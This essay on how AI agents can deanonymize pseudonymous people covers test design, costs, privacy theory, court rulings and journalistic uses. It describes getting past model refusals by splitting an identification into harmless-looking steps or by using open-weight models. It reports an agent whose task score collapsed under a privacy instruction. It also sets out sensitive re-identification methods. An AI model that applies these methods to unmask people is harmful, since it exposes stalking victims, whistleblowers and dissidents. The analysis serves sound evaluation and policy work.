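A test has to examine the agent's searches as well as its final answer, because even an agent that scores zero may have found the person's name or given details that could identify them. Under the instruction, Gemini still retrieved pages naming the person for 62% of the interviews. Across all the models, 58% of the answers that withheld a name described the person, and one gave a research field, a post and two institutions. A user could paste such a description into a search engine to look for the person.

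A sound test also has to check whether the model remains useful, since a model that refuses everything never identifies anyone. When Ko and colleagues told agents to protect privacy, GPT-5's success rate at finding a particular person fell from 85% to 2%, while its score for completing the assigned task fell only from 0.87 to 0.82. Claude 4.5's success rate fell from 98% to 3%, but its task score fell from 0.99 to 0.45.

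A model's willingness to help depends on how someone asks. Lermen and colleagues' pipeline consists of summarizing, searching and ranking, and each step looks harmless by itself. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) found answers that gave only partial help. Asked about classifying people's politics from their posts, ChatGPT described suitable language features and types of model, then said it couldn't provide a runnable script. A yes-or-no score would hide that the help was partial. The answer is also weak evidence of skill, since a model can explain a method from a textbook without being able to carry it out.

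In a fair test, evaluators would ask openly for an identification, then break the same task into harmless-looking steps, and record refusals separately both times. The second result is closer to what a determined person could get. Testing open-weight models is another check, because anyone can download and run them without a provider's safeguards. Two of them, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, were among the five most accurate configurations in Wen and Li's study.

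### Comparing at equal cost

Practical obscurity depends on how much it costs to identify someone, so a test that reports only accuracy would miss the effect of a fall in that cost. Paleka and colleagues' contest with private investigators compared costs, but the investigators were allowed to use AI services, so it can't show how professionals would do without them. A better design would give the same questions to investigators with ordinary tools, investigators with the AI agent, and the agent alone, with the same budget for each, and repeat the comparison at several budgets. It should also include the cheapest existing tool for the task, as Bellingcat's photograph trial did with Google Lens.

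Average token use can be misleading because some cases are far harder than others. *AMLBench* (2026), which tests agents on tracing stolen cryptocurrency, reports token use for each of its 24 cases. GPT-6 Astra used an average of 1.73 million tokens per case, ranging from 0.09 million to 7.13 million, and three cases accounted for about 37% of the total. Someone with a single target could need as little as 5% of the average or about four times the average.

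The total cost should also include labor. An investigator who helped identify people in photographs from the Epstein files told Indicator, a publication about digital investigations, that running face recognition on 25,000 images cost about $200. Subscriptions to face search services cost less than that, and the investigator's own time was by far the largest cost.

The most useful figure is the cost of each correct identification, and this depends on the match rate. Suppose an agent with the error rates in the example above charges $2 per account, and a person at $72 an hour spends an hour checking each name it gives. For 1,000 accounts, the results would be:

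| Match rate | Right names | Wrong names | Computing cost per right name | With checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 250 | 30 | $8 | $89 |
| 0.01 | 5 | about 10 | $400 | $622 |

The $8 figure applies to a search in which half the targets were known to be in the pool. Searching among strangers would cost fifty times as much for the computing alone.

### Weighing errors by the harm they do

The investigator who spoke to Indicator used cautious settings that missed many more people than they misidentified, reasoning that a wrong name is much worse than no name. Ordinary accuracy scores treat the two as equally bad.

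Suppose system A names 60 of 100 people correctly and 10 wrongly, while system B names 45 correctly and 1 wrongly. A is more accurate, but if each wrong name cancels out five right ones, A scores 10 and B scores 40. Their scores are equal when a wrong name cancels out about 1.7 right ones, and B scores higher when the penalty is any larger.

How much weight to give correct and wrong names depends on why someone is running the test. For a newspaper trying to identify a soldier in a video, a correct name is a success. For a whistleblower, a correct name is the worst result, and a wrong one harms somebody else instead. No single score suits both cases, so testers should publish the raw counts and state any weights separately. For a dossier, they should also record how serious each false statement is, since a wrong graduation year matters much less than a criminal record that belongs to a namesake.

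### A test protocol

Each kind of task needs its own material and measures.

| Task | Material | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Geolocation | Unpublished photographs, including interiors and residential streets | Share within 100 m and 1 km, median error |
| Authorship | Unpublished texts by both obscure and famous writers | Right names, wrong names and abstentions |
| Linkage and naming | Volunteers' second accounts, plus accounts with no match | TPR, FMR and FPIR |
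| Dossiers | Volunteers' answers to questions set in advance | Share answered, false statements by severity |
| Incident attribution | Simulated incidents with planted false clues | Accuracy at each level of responsibility, share of false clues accepted |

Second accounts that people have tried to keep hidden would fill the largest gap in the evidence. Their owners can volunteer them for the test, and an intermediary can hold the correct matches until the agent has finished. People with the most to lose still won't volunteer, but the results would come from people who were really hiding. With 300 volunteers, a measured recall of 50% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

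To get accounts without a match, testers can remove each owner from a fixed pool of candidates. They can't remove anyone from the open web, but they can use accounts written for invented people, so that any name the agent gives is wrong. People should write these accounts, because models are fairly good at recognizing AI prose and an agent might abstain for that reason alone. If the agent named no one for 3,000 such accounts, testers could be fairly confident that its false positive identification rate (FPIR) was below 0.1%.

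An ethics board should approve the study, and volunteers should be able to read what the agent found about them, have it deleted, and withdraw. Their consent doesn't cover other people, such as relatives whose photos the agent finds or strangers it names by mistake. Testers should therefore tell the agent to investigate relatives only as far as the task requires, and should delete wrong names after counting them.

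Evaluators should run each case several times, with and without web access, and report correct answers, wrong answers, abstentions, refusals and technical failures separately. They should give precision for several match rates and mark any figure for a pool larger than the one tested as an extrapolation. They should include failed attempts, subscriptions and human checking in the costs, and report both the average and the range across cases.

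Developers are best placed to run these tests because they can search their own training data for the test material and test a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse. Anthropic already publishes geolocation results for its Claude models, and these results cover part of one row of the table. Wen and Li argue that safety testing before a model's release should explicitly include re-identification.

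Publishing a test in full could help people repeat the identifications. Ko and colleagues released the code for InferLink, which uses invented people, but omitted the evidence trails from the AOL cases. Lermen and colleagues published some of the prompts for summarizing accounts but withheld their web agent, its tool settings and the processed profiles. This division is reasonable because outsiders need the task definitions, scoring rules, error counts and costs to judge a result, but not the names or the clues that led to them.

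Withholding the data makes a result harder to check, and a hosted test could partly solve this. Wen and Li are designing one that would let other researchers use their interviews under controlled access, without receiving the transcripts or the answers. It will need to prevent leaks through the models' output, because an agent that succeeds produces a name the service is meant to protect.

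## Whether assembling public facts violates privacy

An agent can find out who tramline7 is without opening a single page that was closed to the public. It may need only forum posts, race results and a staff directory, so some people would say it has not violated anyone's privacy. The argument that it can has four premises:

1. The cost of combining scattered public traces was people's main protection.
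2. AI cuts that cost sharply.
3. Cheaper investigation reaches people whom nobody would previously have paid to investigate.
4. Publishing a fact in one setting is not consent to its use in every other.

If all four are true, a person can lose privacy even if nobody has used a secret source. The first three are factual claims, and by themselves they show only that people have become easier to find. The fourth is a moral claim, and without it the argument doesn't show that anyone has been wronged.

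### Practical obscurity

The first premise was central to an American case about criminal records. A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the FBI, under the Freedom of Information Act, for its records on four members of a family whose company had allegedly won defense contracts through a corrupt congressman. According to the Committee, the FBI released the dead men's files but withheld the last living brother's. An appeals court considered his privacy interest minimal because the reporters wanted only matters of public record, such as arrests and convictions.

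The US Supreme Court disagreed in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). It saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerized summary in one place. It reasoned that if the facts had been freely available, the reporters would not have needed to ask for them. The Court took the phrase "practical obscurity" from the government's argument. It also wrote that a compilation's power to affect privacy "outstrips the combined power of the bits of information contained within".

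The ruling interprets one exemption in one law, and a footnote distinguishes that question from whether someone can sue for invasion of privacy and what the Constitution protects. The ruling let the FBI withhold its compilation, but CBS could still send reporters to every courthouse to make their own, which would have been very expensive in 1989. An agent can now search many court records online, so withholding the compilation protects people less than it did. Some records are still hard to find because, according to Bellingcat's *US court case databases*, some states have digitized cases back to the 1980s and others only those from the past ten years.

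### Had the cost already fallen?

Companies were combining personal records long before language models existed. In 1990, the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced a CD-ROM with the addresses, marital status, incomes and buying habits of about 120 million Americans. They canceled it after about 30,000 letters of protest, but the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum notes in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* (1998) that ordinary data gathering had by then far surpassed it. Search engines then made it easy for anyone to look up a name. On this view, AI continues a long decline in privacy.

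That is largely right for addresses and phone numbers, but data brokers mostly sell standard records filed under legal names. A broker could have sold the hospital every employee's address without being able to say which employee was complaining about the centrifuge. As Lermen and colleagues point out, identifying that person still took skilled work.

AI agents reduce the work of assembling public facts about a person. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026), agents tried to identify people from records of their movements, at an average of 17 minutes and $2.24 per attempt. The paper attributes their advantage more to low cost, the ability to run many searches at once and the absence of human involvement than to speed on any one case. Removing the human also removes someone who might object, such as a private investigator who can ask why a client wants the address of a woman who has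 moved away.

The third premise follows from ordinary incentives. A landlord might pay up to $30 to learn whether an applicant has ever complained online about a landlord. That landlord would not hire the investigators from the earlier contest, who cost $284, but might order the agent's $16 search on every applicant. Most renters and job applicants could be newly at risk.

The people in the tests may have been unusually exposed, but the argument holds even if most people can't be identified. Even the 3% recall for Reddit users with one film in common would identify 30,000 out of a million such users, though the rate would probably be lower in so large a pool. The risk to an average person may therefore be small, but tramline7 can't know whether the next post will make identification possible.

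### Is public information free to use?

Some philosophers reject the fourth premise. Nissenbaum quotes William Parent, who held that information documented in a public place "cannot without glaring paradox be called private". The usual defense of this position, which she calls the knock-down argument, is that people are free to notice and discuss what is in plain view, and that stopping them would restrict their liberty.

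An American court applied this reasoning in *United States v. Scott*, where tax agents had pieced together documents that a man had shredded into strips about 4 millimeters wide and thrown away. The court allowed it, reasoning that officials may apply "human ingenuity and scientific advances" to evidence they can freely collect. The same argument could defend the use of an AI agent to piece together someone's life from old posts.

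Nissenbaum replies with the example of a man going about his day. One person notices his clothes, another sees him buy three cases of wine, a third overhears him discussing his son with a teacher, and a fourth sees him at a march for gay and lesbian rights. Each of them learns little, but someone who collected all four observations and stored them permanently would have a profile the man had never given to anyone.

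Nissenbaum's standard is contextual integrity, under which information should move according to the norms of the setting it came from. Patients tell doctors about their illnesses, for example, without expecting their employers to find out. In *Privacy in Context* (2010), she describes privacy as a right to have information flow appropriately, rather than as secrecy or control over information.

*Contextual Integrity*, a lecture on the theory, breaks each flow of information into five parts: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which it is passed on. When tramline7 complains about night shifts, tramline7 is both subject and sender, the recipients are the forum's readers, the information is about work, and the terms include posting under a pseudonym. If an agent puts the same post in a dossier for the hospital's managers, the subject and type of information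 stay the same, but the sender, recipient and terms change.

The knock-down argument is persuasive against a ban on noticing things. A colleague who reads the forum and recognizes the centrifuge has done nothing wrong. But being free to look out of a window does not give a neighbor the right to record everyone who passes for ten years and sell the list to their employers. A law could restrict the recording and selling without restricting what people may look at.

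Contextual integrity has its own difficulty because norms change. If employers routinely order dossiers, applicants will come to expect them, and dossiers would then be acceptable under a theory based only on custom. Nissenbaum therefore also asks whether a new practice serves the purposes of its setting. A forum where laboratory staff compare problems would work badly if managers could see who wrote each post. But people often disagree about a setting's purpose. A hospital might argue that the purpose of hiring is to select trustworthy staff and that dossiers help.

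The fourth premise is therefore reasonable, but it supports only the conclusion that someone can be wronged through the use of public facts alone. Whether a particular dossier wrongs its subject depends on who ordered it, why, and what other interests are at stake.

### How courts treat many small observations

American courts faced a similar problem when police began tracking suspects electronically. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts unreasonable searches, but police have generally been free to watch people in public. In *United States v. Maynard*, an appeals court held that GPS tracking could become a search if it went on long enough, even though no single moment of tracking was a search. The legal scholar Orin Kerr called this the mosaic theory, and asked in *Applying the Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment to Disclosure of Stored Records* (2011) how much surveillance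 would count as a search. In *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012), he urged courts to reject the theory because it would be very difficult to apply.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police conduct a search when they obtain a week of location records from a suspect's phone company. The Court held that people can reasonably expect privacy in the whole of their movements, even though others can see them in public and the phone company has the records. According to *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, many lower courts have since focused on the type of information police obtained, which is easier to judge than whether they obtained too much of it.

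The Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a bank robbery, police used a warrant to get anonymized locations from Google for phones within 150 meters of the bank, narrowed the list, and then deanonymized three users by obtaining their names. The government argued that two hours of location data revealed too little to count as a search. The Court disagreed, holding that Fourth Amendment protection does not depend on how much information police obtain. It left open whether the warrant was valid.

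*Chatrie* protects phone records better than it protects tramline7. If protection depends on the type of information, police may read each public post, and only something like the mosaic theory would treat 500 posts together differently from each post alone. A future court might extend the protection, since the privacy scholar Daniel Solove (TeachPrivacy, 2026) reads *Chatrie* to mean that people can keep a reasonable expectation of privacy even in public. But the Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so it would not stop an employer or a stalker from compiling the posts.

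In *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), the EU's highest court held that a search engine may have to remove links from the results for a person's name even if the linked pages are lawful. A newspaper had lawfully published a notice in 1998 of an auction to recover a Spanish man's social security debts. The notice still appeared in searches for his name years after the matter was resolved, so he asked Spain's data protection authority to have Google remove the links, as the law firm Hunton recounts. The court reasoned that searching for a name gives anyone a structured overview of a person's life, from facts that would otherwise have been very hard to connect. The public's interest in the information can outweigh the person's right to have links removed, for example if the person has a role in public life.

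This remedy works best against someone who searches by name. The page stays online, and a search for the address of the auctioned property might still find it. A curious neighbor probably wouldn't try that search, but an agent that runs dozens of queries might.

### Five hard cases

An abuse survivor might move to another city, where her running club publishes race results, her employer posts a staff photograph, and a friend tags her in a picture. Each disclosure is normal in its setting, but an AI system that combined them for her former partner could get her killed. He also has an advantage over most searchers because he knows her habits and would recognize her in a photograph. Many US states restrict access to court records about victims of domestic violence, but that doesn't hide the race results. The same kind of AI system could help her find these disclosures first, at a cost of about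 16 cents per person in *Social-HUMINT*. She would still have to persuade the club, the employer and the friend to remove them.

The searcher looking for a **dissident** may be a government that can arrest people on weak evidence. A newspaper needs high precision before it names someone, but a secret police force may be willing to question five innocent people to find one critic. MIT Technology Review's *How LLMs could supercharge mass surveillance in the US* (2026) notes that models can also identify a writer's native language. This could help a government pick out exiles who write in English. Contextual integrity can't rely on custom alone, because in a country where informing on neighbors is normal, handing over a dissident's name would follow the local norm.

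A whistleblower is often one of a small group, so even a rough profile can narrow the search to one or two people. Suppose one technician at a hospital leaks patient records for money, and another reveals that managers falsified test results. An agent could search for both in the same way. The hospital has good reason to look for the first technician, while the public has good reason to protect the second. Distinguishing the two cases on privacy grounds requires judging what each person disclosed, and the managers accused of falsifying results should not make that judgment.

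An anonymous harasser also benefits from practical obscurity. A woman who receives threats from a pseudonymous account may have no way to learn whether the sender lives nearby except by identifying them from public information, particularly if the police show little interest. Most forums that allow pseudonyms forbid threats, so giving the harasser's name to the platform or the police fits the forum's norms. Publishing the name is much harder to justify, because the match may be wrong and a crowd may punish the person before anyone has checked it.

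The strength of a public official's privacy claim over a second account depends on the account's content. In the *Reporters Committee* case, Justice Blackmun accepted the result but objected to a rule that covered every criminal record. He thought that a congressional candidate convicted of tax fraud five years earlier had, by running for office, given up any interest in hiding the conviction. An official who secretly uses a second account to promote a company they regulate has a similarly weak claim, but one who uses it to take part in a support group for parents of sick children has a strong claim.

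But someone may have to identify the account before they can tell which kind it is. *Chatrie* rejected the idea that a search becomes harmless if it finds nothing intimate, because an officer can't know the result in advance. The same reasoning counts against unmasking every account an official might own in the hope of finding something. Investigating an account that has already been used to reveal confidential government business is much easier to justify.

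### Stalkers, companies and governments

A stalker usually wants one person's location, so a single correct answer can cause serious harm. In 1999, a man in New Hampshire bought a young woman's work address from the online investigation firm Docusearch and killed her outside her workplace. The firm had obtained the address through a phone call under false pretenses, rather than from public sources alone. In 2003, the state's highest court ruled that firms selling such information must take reasonable care, because stalking is a foreseeable risk.

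There is much less evidence that AI agents have helped stalkers find people. Lermen and colleagues describe a stalker only as a possible attacker. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, ChatGPT generated an explanation of how to combine property records, court records and social media to infer a person's address and daily routine. This shows that the advice was available, but not that anyone acted on it. In a documented misuse of AI, members of the public tried to unmask the immigration agent in Minneapolis in January 2026, but the AI-generated face was useless for finding him.

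There may be few reported cases because stalking seldom requires an agent, since many victims are former partners whose habits the stalker already knows. Agents may also be involved without anyone noticing, because victims rarely learn how they were found and the chat logs belong to the user and the AI company. Since agent use could go unnoticed, the lack of reported cases is weak evidence of safety, though it isn't evidence of harm either.

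Companies can profit from profiles without knowing anyone's name. In a study described by the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research center, language models inferred personal traits from more than 435,000 Facebook ads shown to 891 people. Even short browsing sessions were enough to build profiles. The ads shown to one user are not public information, and the study did not find companies using this method to harm people, but it shows how a profile could be built from material few people would think to hide. An insurer might use such a profile to charge a customer slightly more, and the customer would probably never find out why.

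Governments can combine public posts with data they buy or already hold, and they can detain or deport people. In *AI and Spying* (2026), security researcher Bruce Schneier distinguishes surveillance, which records where someone went and whom they met, from spying, which records what they said. He argues that mass spying is about to begin, because spying used to require a person to listen or read, and a language model can now do the reading.

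In March 2025, the news site Axios reported that the US State Department was starting an AI-assisted review of student visa holders' social media accounts. At a trial in Boston that July, an immigration enforcement official testified that analysts had compiled reports on student protesters. Many of the names came from Canary Mission, a website that publishes profiles of pro-Palestinian activists. In September, the judge ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for deportation over their political speech. The testimony was mainly about human analysts' work, so it is better evidence of how a government may use dossiers than of what AI contributed.

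The US government and AI companies also disagree about future uses. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reports that the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies in May 2026 to use their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Anthropic, whose earlier contract had prohibited using its model for mass domestic surveillance, was in a public dispute with the Pentagon. "Lawful" use could include a lot of surveillance if officials can buy data that they would need a warrant to demand. The deals are not evidence that mass surveillance has taken place.

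### Wrong names and self-censorship

A wrong identification is a different harm from a loss of privacy. A more accurate agent misidentifies fewer people but exposes more of those who were hiding. Improving precision therefore helps the runner whom the hospital mistakes for tramline7, but doesn't protect the real tramline7's privacy.

People wrongly matched to an account can also lose privacy. To prove that they don't own it, they might have to show their employer where they were on certain nights or which other accounts they use. Even that may not be enough, because nobody can easily prove that they have no second account.

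People can censor themselves even if nobody runs a search, because self-censorship depends on what they believe others can find out. At the Boston trial, noncitizen professors testified that they had held back from publishing, protesting or traveling for fear of deportation. An earlier study by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that fewer people read Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects after news of the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance broke in June 2013. Both cases concerned a government and neither involved fear of AI deanonymization, so we can't infer from them how many people would stop posting because an employer might unmask them.

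The people who stop posting may not be those at greatest risk. In the authorship tests, models hardly ever recognized writers they knew little about, but an obscure writer who reads only about the successes might still stop posting. Other people lose useful information too. If tramline7 deletes the complaints about the centrifuge, a technician at another hospital whose centrifuge has the same fault will no longer find them.

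## Use by journalists and human rights investigators

Deleting a complaint about a centrifuge can also destroy evidence. If managers at tramline7's hospital falsified test results, old forum posts might show that the machine was broken on days when the laboratory reported results from it. A reporter with an AI agent could use the same methods as a stalker to find those posts, and perhaps a manager's own pseudonymous account. Unlike the stalker, the reporter has to show that the findings are true and that the public has a reason to know them.

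### Searching the Epstein files

On January 30, 2026, the US Department of Justice released about three million pages of records on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who died in jail in 2019 while facing sex-trafficking charges. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent that *The New York Times* built to search the records.

Reporters typed questions in plain English, and a language model turned them into SQL database queries. If a reporter asked what was new about someone, the Engine looked for pages in the release that mentioned the person, then for earlier *Times* articles, then for other outlets' headlines about Epstein. It combined the results into a report that cited each record. It could also find photographs inside the documents, because a vision-language model had captioned them beforehand.

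Much of the release repeated older material, so the *Times* developed a method called Diff to detect duplicate pages. Diff computes an embedding of each page's text and a 64-value fingerprint of its appearance, which records where the page gets lighter or darker. For pages that have both, the similarity is:

similarity = (text similarity + visual similarity + 1) / 3

The 1 comes from a constant that prevents blank pages from giving an undefined result. Diff flags a pair as duplicates if their similarity is 0.92 or above. Two scans of one letter might score 0.98 for text and 0.90 for appearance, giving a similarity of 0.96, so Diff would correctly flag them. But bank statements for two different months, printed on the same form, might score 0.90 and 0.95, giving a similarity of 0.95, so Diff would wrongly flag them too.

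Such mistakes were common. When Nguyen and colleagues later checked a sample of 400 pairs, they estimated Diff's recall at 86% and its precision at only 28%. Diff had flagged about 630,000 pages, so roughly 450,000 were not true duplicates. The *Times* accepted this to remove as much repeated material as possible, but the paper's sample query drops every flagged page. If the government had released a page twice with different redactions, a reporter who saw only the filtered results could miss a name that was visible in just one copy. Nguyen and colleagues consider such pairs the most useful near-duplicates and the easiest to miss.

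By mid-June, more than 100 journalists had asked the Engine 4,500 questions. It wrote roughly 60 reports on particular subjects, at least 20 of which contributed to published stories. The *Times* told reporters to distrust the Engine's statistical claims, check every finding against the cited documents and add their own reporting. Most leads failed these checks, and many of the queries that never became stories concerned living people and unproven allegations. Publishing the Engine's reports directly could therefore have harmed many people.

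Nobody compared the Engine with reporters working without it, so the 20 stories don't show how much it added. It was also mostly used to search for names that reporters already had, which is easier than identifying a stranger. In one exception, it was used to look for the author of an anonymous document by finding similar writing elsewhere in the files where the name had been left visible. Nguyen and colleagues don't report whether the match was right.

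Few published investigations describe using AI to name an unknown person. An investigator described one example to Indicator, a face recognition search of 25,000 Epstein images. A campaign to name masked immigration officers is more contested, and is easier to judge against the rules that professional investigators follow.

### The rules of open-source investigation

The main written standard is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which the UN human rights office (OHCHR) produced with the University of California, Berkeley. It is meant for journalists and others who investigate war crimes and human rights violations. It sets out principles rather than recommending particular tools, so it can also be applied to AI agents.

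Investigators should first preserve posts, because posts can disappear. For evidence that may go to court, they should save at least the web address, the page's source code and an image of the full page. They should also compute a hash of each saved file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the account tramline7 deletes its complaint about the centrifuge, a matching hash can show that the reporter's copy hasn't changed since the reporter saved it, but not that the complaint was true or who wrote it.

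Investigators then verify the source, the file and the content. A video should be internally consistent, but it also needs corroboration from information outside the video. OHCHR warns about circular reporting, the mistake the hospital's investigators made when they counted one company's findings twice.

The Protocol also requires investigators to record their reasoning. They should write down their research question, assumptions, search terms and tools, and test several explanations instead of favoring one. If they use automated software, they or its developers must be able to explain it in court. The Protocol calls for special caution in identifying people from their features, which usually takes a trained forensic expert.

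### Which rules a model's answer can meet

An agent can preserve evidence more consistently than a tired person because it can log every query and save and hash every page it opens. It has to do this during the search. A chatbot's answer that only links to a page doesn't preserve the evidence, because the link may later stop working.

Corroboration is harder. An agent can look for a second source and trace where that source got its information, but a second answer from the same model does not corroborate the first. Asking a different model may not help either, since both models could have learned the same false claim from one web page.

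A model's answer alone does not meet the rule on recorded reasoning. Models can invent reasons for a correct answer, as with the imaginary letters on the Ukrainian bus stop, and in Bellingcat's trials, reprinted by GIJN, even the best tools sometimes presented wrong answers with confidence. A log shows which pages an agent read, but neither the user nor the developer can fully explain why the model inferred a particular name from them, so a person has to redo that inference.

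A reporter can test whether a name is ready to publish by setting aside the model's conclusions and checking whether the remaining evidence still supports it. Suppose an agent attributes a pseudonymous account defending the hospital to the laboratory's director because the writing styles match. That attribution depends entirely on the model's judgment, so it fails the test. If the reporter also finds a saved post in which the account's owner mentions giving a talk that Tuesday, and the conference program lists the director as the only speaker from the hospital that day, the reporter can explain that evidence to an editor or a judge. The reporter should still ask the director for comment, a step the Protocol doesn't cover because it excludes contact with individuals.

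An accurate identification can still be wrong to publish. The Protocol says investigators should collect information only if they need it for a stated purpose and the collection is proportionate. It also says analyses should include personal details only with the consent of the people involved. Taken literally, the consent rule would stop investigators from naming a war criminal who objected. The Protocol is therefore more useful for checking whether a name is accurate than for deciding whether to publish it. An editor has to make that decision by weighing what the public could do with the name against the harm that publishing it could cause.

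### Naming masked immigration officers

Officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) often wear masks during arrests. *AI is unmasking ICE officers. Can Washington do anything about it?* (Ng, 2025) describes how Dominick Skinner, an activist in the Netherlands, was trying to identify them. An AI tool generates a guess at an officer's whole face from a screenshot of an arrest video. Volunteers then search for that face with services such as PimEyes, which often lead to social media profiles. Skinner estimated that the group had publicly identified at least 20 masked officers this way. Their website, the ICE List, had published more than 100 names in all, including those of office staff.

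Skinner said the tool could reveal a face if at least 35% of it was visible. Techdirt's *Activists Are Using AI To ‘Identify’ ICE Officers* rejects that claim and considers such a tool untrustworthy whether police or activists use it. A 2019 Georgetown study cited by Ng found that American police departments had done something similar, running face searches on altered photographs and artists' sketches.

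The AI-generated face that led people to the wrong men after the Minneapolis shooting in January 2026 did not match the agent's real face, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti’s killing is the latest altered photo*.

Skinner acknowledged that about 60% of the matches were wrong, and said volunteers verified them by another process before publishing any names. The safety of the method depends almost entirely on that process. Out of 100 matches, 40 would be right and 60 wrong. If the volunteers kept all the right ones and caught 90% of the wrong ones, they would publish 46 names, 6 of them wrong. To reduce the share of wrong names to 1%, they would have to catch more than 99% of the errors.

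To confirm a match, the volunteers would need independent evidence, such as a court filing that places the officer at the arrest, because comparing the faces again would only repeat the search. Skinner did not describe the volunteers' process in detail, and ICE did not comment on whether the names were right, so the real error rate is unknown.

### Accountability and officers' safety

The argument for naming officers is that they can detain people and use force, and people they injure can't easily complain about an officer they can't identify. New York passed a law in 2026 that forbids officers to hide their faces. When the federal government sued over it, the state's attorney general said that masked officers "intentionally evade accountability", according to Filter's *Sowing Fear*. Masks also help impostors. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project cites an FBI warning about criminals who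 posed as ICE agents to commit robberies, kidnappings and sexual assaults. The risk of impostors is a good argument for visible identification during an arrest, but not for naming officers online a week later, when it is too late to help someone decide whether to open the door.

ICE told Ng that the masks were "for safety, not secrecy", and that lists of names threatened officers' lives and led people to target their families. Skinner replied that the ICE List gives no addresses or contact details, but conceded that a name is enough to find them. Data brokers sell such information on most Americans, and an AI agent can now compile a dossier from a name for the price of a meal, so leaving out the address protects an officer much less than it once did.

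The size of the danger is disputed. The Intercept (2025) argued that the government's figures on assaults against officers were unverified, and that officials had used the word "assault" for filmed incidents in which politicians assaulted nobody. In *DOJ sues states that rejected ICE requests for undercover license plates*, Belanger (2026) reported that the government kept accusing monitoring sites of doxing (publishing people's private details to expose them to harm) without showing evidence. The risk isn't negligible even if the evidence of past attacks is weak, because one attack could kill an officer, a relative, or a stranger the list misidentified.

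Badge numbers could meet much of the need for accountability at less risk. In February 2026, a federal judge blocked California's ban on masks for federal agents because it did not also cover state officers, but she left in place a requirement that agents display their agency and badge number. She also found that officers could do their jobs without masks (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). With a badge number, a victim can file a complaint without publicizing where to find the officer, but this only provides accountability if someone investigates the complaint. If an agency refuses to identify an officer who has shot someone, the case for a newspaper to publish the name is strong, provided it has evidence like the court records in Minneapolis. An AI-generated face is not enough evidence to name anyone, and the case for listing an office worker is weak.

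Ng reported that Skinner's project was legal under existing US law. A Republican bill would make it a crime to publish a federal officer's name with intent to obstruct a criminal investigation. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology instead favored letting people remove their personal information from the internet. That would protect both officers and the people they arrest, without making officers' names secret.

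### Whether watchdogs or the powerful gain more

A small newspaper can afford a $16 agent even if it could never afford a private investigator. A government agency could already afford investigators, so on price alone the newspaper seems to gain more, but the two differ in how much checking they need to do.

Replacing human investigators with an agent benefits organizations more if they tolerate more errors, because they spend less on verification. Suppose a newspaper spends ten hours, at $72 an hour, verifying each investigation before it publishes. At the costs from the earlier contest, switching to the agent lowers the newspaper's cost per investigation from $1,004 to $736, so the same budget covers about a third more investigations. An agency that acts on unverified results would see its cost fall from $284 to $16, and could investigate almost 18 times as many people on the same budget.

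ICE appears to tolerate a high risk of error when it uses its face recognition app. EPIC (2025), a privacy organization, cites reports that ICE can treat a match as definitive proof of someone's immigration status even when other evidence contradicts it. A newspaper that did the same could face a ruinous libel suit.

Governments also have data that no reporter can search. Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026) describes a plan to give more than 1,200 local police departments an app that compares faces with 250 million government records. Governments can demand private records too. Scripps News' *Judge orders Mamdani to comply with ICE records request in NYC* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a judge ordered New York City to comply with a federal subpoena for information about residents of a homeless shelter. Reporters can request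 public records, but agencies can often refuse or delay.

Later that month, the ACLU sued over what it called an abuse of grand jury subpoenas to identify anonymous critics of ICE on social media, according to ABC News' *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026). A government that can get a name from a platform doesn't need to infer it from writing style, so AI may help it less than it helps a reporter. But a subpoena creates a legal record that someone can challenge. If officials instead use an AI agent to identify a critic from public posts, they don't have to tell any platform, and the critic may never find out.

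Officials can also identify the people who monitor them. NPR (2026) collected dozens of accounts of confrontations with immigration officers. In some, agents photographed activists' and journalists' faces or license plates, called them by name or led them to their own homes. An officer who learns an observer's name may be able to detain them, a power reporters don't have when they identify an officer for a story.

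Cheaper investigation helps watchdogs because they often need only one well-documented case. A newspaper with $5,000 can't investigate everyone in a city, but it could check whether a hospital director secretly owns the company that repairs the hospital's centrifuges. A newspaper gains most when a powerful person has left public traces, and least when the evidence is in a government database. Vetted access to stronger tools could help reporters, but someone would have to decide who qualifies as a reporter.

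### Journalists' own sources

When the *Times* used its Engine to try to identify who wrote an anonymous document, that person was a subject of the investigation. A company could use the same technique on a leaked memo that a newspaper has published in full. The company would have an advantage over the newspaper because it holds thousands of its employees' emails to compare with the memo and knows who had access to the facts in it.

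Suppose a technician on a hospital's forty-person night shift tells a reporter about falsified results. Quoting the technician's message exactly would give the hospital a writing sample. Paraphrasing it would hide much of the style, but a detail that only three people knew would still narrow the search to those three. OHCHR advises investigators to leave out or redact material that could endanger sources, even if it is publicly available. For newsrooms whose sources could be identified with AI, that includes details that look harmless separately, such as a tram delay or the date of a shift.

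The reporter's tools can expose the source too. The Protocol warns that companies may give in to government pressure to hand over private information. The *Times* hosted the Engine's chat interface itself but kept the documents in BigQuery, a Google database service. That carried little risk because the government had already released the files. But if a reporter uploaded the technician's message to an outside service, the hospital or the police might try to get it from the company without going through the newspaper.

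A complete log of an investigation can increase the risk to a source, because it may include the source's name. The Protocol allows investigators to keep confidential methods and sources out of their reports, but a court might still demand the log. It is safer to keep the source's identity out of the agent's files from the start and record it separately, if at all.

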